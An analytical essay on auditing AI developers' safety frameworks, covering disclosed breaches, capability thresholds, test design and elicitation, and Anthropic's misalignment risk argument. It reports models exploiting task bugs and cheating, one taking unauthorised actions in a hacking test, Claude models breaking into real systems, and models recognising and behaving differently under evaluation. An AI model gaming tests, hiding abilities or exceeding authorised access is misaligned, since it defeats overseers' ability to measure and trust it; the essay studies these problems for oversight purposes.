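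The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that assesses more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper discloses that the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

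### Breaches that developers have disclosed

Anthropic checked its own compliance after a year under its first policy, and in October 2024 it disclosed four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- Staff finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the tests of autonomous ability named in the policy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
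- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety buffer in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up.

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It responded to the elicitation problem by tracking such gaps systematically. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by extending the three-month interval to six months, clarifying when a change of tests requires a change of policy, and noting that its techniques could not yet support confident predictions about the buffer.

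These changes may all have been sensible. Rushed testers get worse results, and Anthropic used the three extra days to improve its elicitation. But Anthropic itself decided that its breaches were minor and that the rules needed more flexibility. An outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusions, and readers would then have had more reason to believe them.

Staff can also find shortfalls like those of 2024 by comparing a policy with a calendar and a test plan. The gap in the filters was larger and harder to see. Roughly 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms, and many of the vendors who vetted them could not have screened out even a less skilled attacker. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read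 the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This gap might not count as a breach under the policy now in force. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. If it found the gap and described it in its next report, it has arguably complied. A reviewer assessing whether the safeguards were adequate would care more that the gap went unnoticed for eleven months.

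Outside events prompted several of Anthropic's other discoveries. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter is from a critic, but its dates come from Anthropic's own account. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, and learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. Self-checking seems to work much better when someone has a reason to look in a particular place. Anthropic concluded from the filter problem that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

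None of this means that Anthropic breaks its rules more often than its rivals do. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by August. Outsiders have to find other lapses themselves. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a summary of tests and results) despite having committed to share evaluation results. The number of breaches a company admits to therefore depends as much on how open it is as on how often it breaks its rules.

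Even at Anthropic, the public may not hear about a breach of the company's policy. Staff can report one anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer, and the board gets an update every quarter. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board but only "may" notify the public. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and so can influence what counts as a breach.

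### When companies write the standard

One objection to compliance reviews is that companies write the standards they are reviewed against. A developer that promises tests "as appropriate" can pass after a year without any, even though one that promises tests every three months would be in breach if it finished three days late. If breaches bring bad publicity, or fines of up to $1 million each under California's law, a prudent lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews of very vague commitments could turn into box-ticking.

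Companies can also change a rule once it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. He thinks rules can sometimes be loosened, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a release is pending.

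Defenders of the system can reply that once promises are public, outsiders can compare them and press for better ones. Some evidence supports this. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier, which makes it harder for those five to call the practices impossible. G42 has committed to yearly external audits of its compliance, and Naver, a South Korean company, to evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Such promises may come more easily to companies whose models are less dangerous. Anthropic clarified two passages of its February policy within six weeks after readers pointed out that they were unclear. It also now promises to let external reviewers of its risk reports publish anything except confidential information, which partly addresses a criterion on which all twelve companies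 had scored zero.

But public promises can also weaken. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that helped with oversight, while its replacement refers to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that the companies' practices may not have changed with the wording, but neither company clearly justified the changes. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, which at least allowed readers to dispute them.

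So the reply is right that outsiders can compare promises, but a comparison doesn't give a company a reason to improve. Compliance reviewers could create some pressure to improve by reporting which promises they couldn't test, as well as which ones the company kept or broke. Homewood and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that reviewers highlight commitments that need a clearer definition. A company with forty promises kept, none broken and thirty too vague to test would then look worse than one with sixty-eight kept and two broken, so companies would have less reason to word their promises vaguely.

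## Auditing where the thresholds lie and whether they were crossed

Capability thresholds are the most important promises in a safety framework, because stronger safeguards are required only when a model crosses one. An auditor can check a threshold only if the framework defines an ability, connects it to a path to harm, gives a measurable sign that a model has the ability, leaves a safety margin, and specifies what happens when results are unclear.

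Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does well on the first two. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes describe the team (millions of dollars, recent PhDs from top programmes), the weapon (at least as damaging as COVID-19) and the experts (perhaps hundreds of people). Anthropic also suggests comparing each model with a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the company instead compared each model with the one before, every step could look small while the total help grew large.

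However, the policy gives no measurable sign that this threshold has been crossed. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine this. In October 2024 it stopped fixing tests in advance, because such tests might miss new dangers or be triggered too early, and because its best tests kept changing. Those are fair reasons, but an auditor then has no score to compare with the policy's careful description of the danger.

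The threshold for automated research does contain numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities improve at double both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

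Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two years of progress into one would therefore require a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Staff could therefore feel several times more productive well before the company reached the threshold.

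Other developers have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put its highest self-improvement threshold at a superhuman research agent, or at producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Either company may have changed its wording since. If AI tripled a company's progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed criterion. A model that could replace every researcher at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind was more explicit about safety margins than Anthropic is now. It used alert thresholds, which are test results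 meant to flag a model before it reached the dangerous level.

### A score close to the threshold

Suppose Heron's developer also has a threshold for automated research, set at 50 out of 100 tasks, and Heron passes 44. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 34 to 54.

If the framework requires the developer to use the best estimate, Heron is below the threshold and the risk from automated research stays "low". If it requires the upper end of the interval, Heron has crossed the threshold and the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Neither reading is a mistake. For any score from 41 to 59, the result depends on whether the developer uses the best estimate or one end of the interval.

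Using the upper end is more cautious, and it also gives developers a reason to test more. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 39 to 49, and Heron would be below the threshold whether judged by the best estimate or the upper end. Under a best-estimate rule, a developer doesn't have this incentive and might even prefer a small, noisy test. The drawback of using the upper end is that developers will sometimes add safeguards to models that didn't need them.

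The rule only helps if the developer chose it before seeing the score. Otherwise the developer can use either the best estimate or the upper end, whichever gives the more convenient answer. An auditor would want a dated record of the rule and a count of how many times the developer ran the test. On a set of 100 tasks, a model that can do half of all such tasks will score 44 or less about 14% of the time. If the developer runs three separate sets of 100 and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 44 or less rises to about 35%.

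If there was no rule, the auditor can't supply one afterwards without making the developer's decision for it. An honest finding would give both verdicts and say that the framework doesn't determine which one applies. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. It would be just as narrow if the tasks were badly chosen or if the testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability.

### A survey of sixteen employees

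Anthropic's February risk report had no score like Heron's for automated research. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered, had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous ability that those tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. METR's tests have run into a similar limit. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

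Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR began its official review in March. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster progress, and let it ask staff questions in a shared chat channel. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing.

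METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* focuses on the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was that replacement was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even sixteen such answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

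Five of the sixteen had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only with people who gave higher answers can bias the result even when everyone is honest, because nobody checks whether an employee who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question.

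METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because the model couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR rated this flaw in the argument a significant problem, even though outside evidence had persuaded it that the risk was very low. It recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in the efficiency of algorithms.

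### Had progress doubled?

By August, Anthropic was estimating the pace of progress directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Yet Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

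METR had much better access than in the spring. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount, use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

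In November, METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed this early warning threshold but that the risk from them was low. Both can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger does. METR and Anthropic also largely agreed about the number. Anthropic's public verdict seems to follow its best estimate, slightly under two, while METR asked whether the true figure could plausibly be two or more. Heron's 44 out of 100 raises the same problem. Anthropic's policy says that automation need only be a "plausible" cause of a doubling, but it doesn't say how sure the company must be that progress has doubled.

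Anthropic's policy can require external review for models that cross the threshold. By concluding that the threshold had not been crossed, the company also determined that it did not have to get such a review. METR conducted its review by agreement instead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covered newer models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed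 give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also considered evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased models. An auditor checking this threshold therefore needs a list of every model used inside the company and the date most employees got access to each.

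METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra notes that it is close to her rough estimate that keeping progress at double the old rate would take 10 times as much labour.

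Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but METR's comparison period differs slightly from the policy's, which is the period of fastest extended progress without much help from AI. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster.

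Anthropic has accepted most of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. White (2026) says in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to a British parliamentary committee, that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions. The letter doesn't mention the threshold, but Anthropic has discussed it in filings to investors. Cotra reports that the company said in a filing early in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Zinner reports that it said in a filing of 10 November that it had done so.

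### When the threshold moves

In August, Anthropic applied a version of the automated research threshold that it had revised on 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date for models. The revision deals with a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI's help doubles it back to that pace. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because if other factors keep slowing progress as AI speeds it up, the result may be a steady trend. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

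Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" with such weapons, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for experts. This is a higher bar, because a model can help significantly without being able to replace an expert. The August report said that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

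Developers can have good reasons to revise their thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running on its own. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't warrant those safeguards, and decided that it should trigger more testing instead. A developer that never corrected such a judgement would waste effort safeguarding models that didn't need it. Revisions can also add protection. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in 2025.

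A company learns most about a threshold when a model is close to it, which is also when the company gains most by moving the threshold. Both of the 2026 changes exclude cases that the earlier wording might have covered. The current policy also lacks the 2025 policy's separate level for models that could do the work of entry-level researchers, although Anthropic says that earlier thresholds may be sensible. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on risk reports and also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If so, revising it breaks no promise, but a finding that a model is below a threshold also means less.

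An auditor can't know a company's motives for changing a threshold, but can check its reasons. Suppose Heron's developer raises its research threshold from 50 tasks to 65 in June, and Heron's successor scores 58 in July. The auditor should first report that the new model is over the old threshold and under the new one, then check dated drafts to see whether anyone proposed the change before staff had seen early scores for the new model. The evidence for the change matters more than its timing. A trial showing that models with scores around 60 barely speed up research would be a good reason to raise the threshold, even if it arrived at a convenient moment, but a memo about the cost of safeguards would not.

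The auditor should also check whether the developer kept the safeguards that the old threshold would have required. If it kept them until an outsider had examined the new wording, it gained little by changing the threshold.

Anthropic already publishes each version of its policy with a date and a short explanation. It explained the May change by saying that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". To test that, an auditor would need the drafts, the discussion of which attackers the old wording had wrongly included, and the biology results that staff had seen by the time of the change.

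## Auditing how the tests were designed

A well-chosen threshold offers little protection if the score comes from a poor test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on tests of AI models for major release decisions, although the tests vary a lot in quality and their validity can be hard to judge. An auditor should ask whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, whether it resembles real use, and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. The auditor should also ask whether they tested the deployed version and kept unfavorable results.

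### Measuring the right danger

A test has construct validity if its score reflects what its designers want to measure. Heron's 200 laboratory questions are a proxy for the risk that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, but a novice might fail for reasons the questions don't cover, such as clumsy hands or not noticing that a step has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a test about pathogens may mostly measure knowledge of general microbiology, and that hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

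To check this, an auditor can list the steps a novice must complete to cause the harm, ask specialists which steps stop most people, and count the questions that bear on those steps. If 150 of the 200 questions cover material found in any textbook, Heron's score could rise a lot without much change in the danger.

Auditors can also check whether tests of the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same ability mostly produced similar rankings, but benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagreed, and their rankings were sometimes negatively correlated. A developer that reports only one refusal benchmark may therefore have largely determined the result by its choice of benchmark. Agreement doesn't prove that tests measure what they are meant to, since two biology tests could agree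 because both measure textbook knowledge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit by Bean and colleagues that found weaknesses in nearly all of the 445 capability benchmarks it examined.

Surveys need the same scrutiny as tests. For its February verdict on automated research, Anthropic surveyed employees and told them that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level that required stronger safeguards. The label on the survey's most important table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead employees to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue. METR recommended using neutral wording and describing how long each participant had used the model.

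### Resembling real use

Team B's attacker comes back to Heron every evening for months, but the laboratory test consists of single questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the roughly 210 safety benchmarks it surveyed also use isolated, single-turn exchanges.

Realistic tests can be risky, however. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network. The institute gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. While looking for a way in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions the institute had not authorised. The institute identified a possible cause: it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. So an auditor shouldn't mark down every artificial test. A developer may have good reason to cut off the internet, as long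 as it allows for the lost realism when it interprets the score.

### How many attempts to allow

Elicitation can change a score more than anything else the testers do. Suppose Heron succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.8^*k*

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 59% |
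| 10 | 89% |

If the threshold is 50%, Heron is below it with three attempts and above it with four. The developer could determine the risk level by choosing the number of attempts, without changing the model.

The right number depends on how easily the attacker can check an answer. Someone writing a program can run ten versions and keep the one that works, so the 89% is fair. Someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that an answer was wrong, which makes the 20% more accurate for them. An auditor should look in the test plan for a reason like this for the choice of number.

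The formula also assumes that Heron has the same chance of success on every task. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest would also average 20%, but its score would still be 20% after ten attempts at each task. The auditor therefore needs the results for each task.

Developers' scores have changed substantially when tests were rerun or rescored. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. When outside researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous at hacking, but its tests had not supported that conclusion. On a set of research tasks, METR had got a score of 0.51 from one of Anthropic's models and Anthropic got 0.21, though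 Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

More capable models have created a further problem, which is how to count a success that the model got by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of human work) that a model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

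| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as success probably overstates a model's ability, but counting it as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be sound, but it rests partly on the developer's own tests.

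### The version tested and the results left out

The right version to test depends on the claim. To find out what Heron can do, testers should use a version that doesn't refuse, because an attacker may get past the refusals. To find out whether the safeguards work, they should use the version that customers get, with its filter and standing instructions. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree".

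An auditor can check for a mismatch by comparing digital fingerprints of the two weight files, since even a tiny change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Matching fingerprints don't rule out differences in filters or tools, so the auditor also needs to compare the settings and put the same questions to both systems. If the developer kept training Heron after the tests, the developer should repeat them or explain why the extra training couldn't have changed the results.

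Missing results are harder to find. Team B's 63% means 126 right answers out of 200. Suppose staff later drop 40 questions as faulty, and Heron had answered 36 of those correctly. The score falls to 90 out of 160, or 56%, which is below Team A's threshold of 60%. If the faults had nothing to do with Heron's answers, Heron would have answered only about 25 of the 40 correctly, so the auditor has reason to be suspicious. The explanation may still be innocent, because a question that reveals its own answer is both faulty and easy. The auditor has to read the 40 questions and find out whether staff chose them before seeing the scores.

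Readers of a published report can rarely make such checks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a list of criteria for what a reader needs to know about a test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23. Some of these omissions may be justified. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the questions in a biosecurity test can be too sensitive to publish, but an auditor working in confidence could see such material.

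### Rerunning tests and registering them in advance

Auditors rarely have time to repeat every test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as mistakes in running the original test or scores that change a lot with small changes in wording.

The easiest check is to mark saved answers again. If the developer marked 5% of answers wrongly, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Getting fresh answers from the model takes more work and gives noisier results. A score on 50 of Heron's questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the auditor should compare answers question by question instead of relying on the totals.

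Outside reviewers might rerun very few of a developer's tests. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It could hardly have repeated all the benchmarks in that time, so any flaw in how Anthropic ran them would carry over into METR's conclusion.

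Auditors use private test sets because a model may have already seen the questions in other sets. If Heron scores 63% on the developer's questions and 45% on equally hard ones that the auditor wrote, it may have learned the first set in training. In a test of a dangerous ability, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The problem is worse in tests of safeguards, where a filter tuned to known attacks will look stronger than it is. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest including marked items in the set so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

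With advance registration, testers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know any results. For Heron, the plan would set the number of attempts, the tools, how testers would handle cheating and when they could drop a question. An auditor can then compare the plan with the report and ask about every difference.

However, registering a plan doesn't make a bad test reliable. METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so nobody could accuse METR of picking 11.3 hours to suit a conclusion, but the number was still unreliable. Anthropic also found that tests change too quickly for a safety framework to specify them years ahead. A plan dated a week before each test would mostly avoid that problem.

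Some testing should stay unscripted, because testers who follow a plan may miss dangers nobody thought of. Testers should label this work as exploratory. Scheming tests look for models secretly doing things their makers don't want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute objected that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses. An anecdote can be a good reason to design a proper test, but developers shouldn't set a risk level based on one alone.

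### When a product can recognise its test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during that test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The laboratories had measured correctly, so an auditor who checked their records would have found nothing wrong. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions while driving the cars on the road. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company took more than a year to admit what the software did.

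Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

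A made-up example shows why this weakens the evidence. Say there is a 10% chance that Heron has a hidden tendency to misbehave, that a test catches such a model 70% of the time, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If Heron passes, the chance of a hidden tendency falls to about 3%. Now suppose that Heron, if it had this tendency, would recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well. The test would catch it only 14% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9%. Tests of ability have the same problem, because a low score could come from a weak model or from one that wasn't trying.

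Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the nonprofit lab Transluce varied who a model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company staff.

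Anthropic's own figures are more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model recognised a test were connected to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An auditor would need to know the direction and size of the effect to decide how far to discount the tests.

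Sometimes test results deserve no weight at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said it was being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was probably more useful to readers than reporting a pass with a caveat.

The equivalent of a road test for an AI model would be to examine its real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. I think Steinhardt's objection rules out relying on samples alone, since the road tests caught Volkswagen only after its cars were on sale.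 Samples can still show whether a model behaves in use as it did in its tests.

### Whether this is still a process audit

An auditor who reruns tests and compares versions still examines outputs, but uses them to judge the developer's method.

If an auditor allows ten attempts where Team A allowed one, and Heron's score jumps, the audit has produced a finding about Heron. It has also shown that the developer's method misses abilities an attacker could use, and that the developer had no good reason to stop at one attempt.

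The objection has some force in practice. Reruns take time and produce impressive numbers, so an auditor with ten days could spend all ten rerunning tests and never ask who chose the number of attempts, or why. It would often be better to rerun one test whose result was close to a threshold and use the remaining days to find out how the developer designed it.

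## Auditing the argument that risk is low

A developer needs an argument to get from test scores to a risk level. Suppose Heron's developer wants to let the model work on the company's own code. The top claim is that this is safe, and three claims support it: Heron is too error-prone to sabotage the code without leaving obvious traces, it has no tendency to try, and human reviewers would catch it if it did. Each supporting claim needs evidence. For the claim about reviewers, the developer planted 20 faults in the code, and the reviewers caught 19. The claim also needs assumptions, such as that Heron's faults would be as easy to spot as the planted ones. An auditor could accept the test result and still reject the claim because they doubt that assumption.

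The auditor also has to work out how the claims combine. For example, the three claims might each have a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The argument then has a 0.1% chance of failing if any one of them is enough to keep the code safe, but a 27% chance if the developer needs all three.

Anthropic calls its arguments risk reports rather than safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that "safety case" might imply that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, when they were describing the risk as they saw it. An auditor can compare a safety case with that fixed level, but after an auditor has checked whether a risk report describes the risk correctly, someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

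### How Anthropic's argument fits together

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 report deals with the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. One of the models covered is Model 2, an unreleased successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

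Anthropic makes eight claims. In the table, "pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many kinds of situation, and "context-dependent" misalignment affects it only in some. Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine the company's oversight without anyone noticing.

| Claim | Content | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Clean test results and monitoring records count for much less |
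| 2 | Known misalignment will do little expected harm | Safety depends on claim 5 |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Safety depends on claim 6 |
| 4 | Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment will do little expected harm | Safety depends on claim 5 |
| 5 | Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safety depends on claims 2 and 4 |
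| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safety depends on claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the routes to catastrophe that matter | The other claims may cover the wrong dangers |
| 8 | Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately poses little risk | A saboteur could cause harm that the other claims leave out |

Anthropic is fairly confident in two lines of defence against known and context-dependent misalignment. It is fairly confident in only one against pervasive misalignment, because "somewhat likely" leaves a lot of room for safeguards to fail. So that part of the argument depends mostly on claim 3.

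Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training it actually used, and its alignment assessment, in which staff test and investigate how a model behaves. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to conclude that it is "very unlikely".

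Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose Heron's developer starts with a 10% estimate that Heron has pervasive misalignment, then runs four checks that would each miss the problem 30% of the time. Four clean results lower the chance to about 0.09% if the checks fail independently, but only to about 3% if anything that gets past one check gets past all of them.

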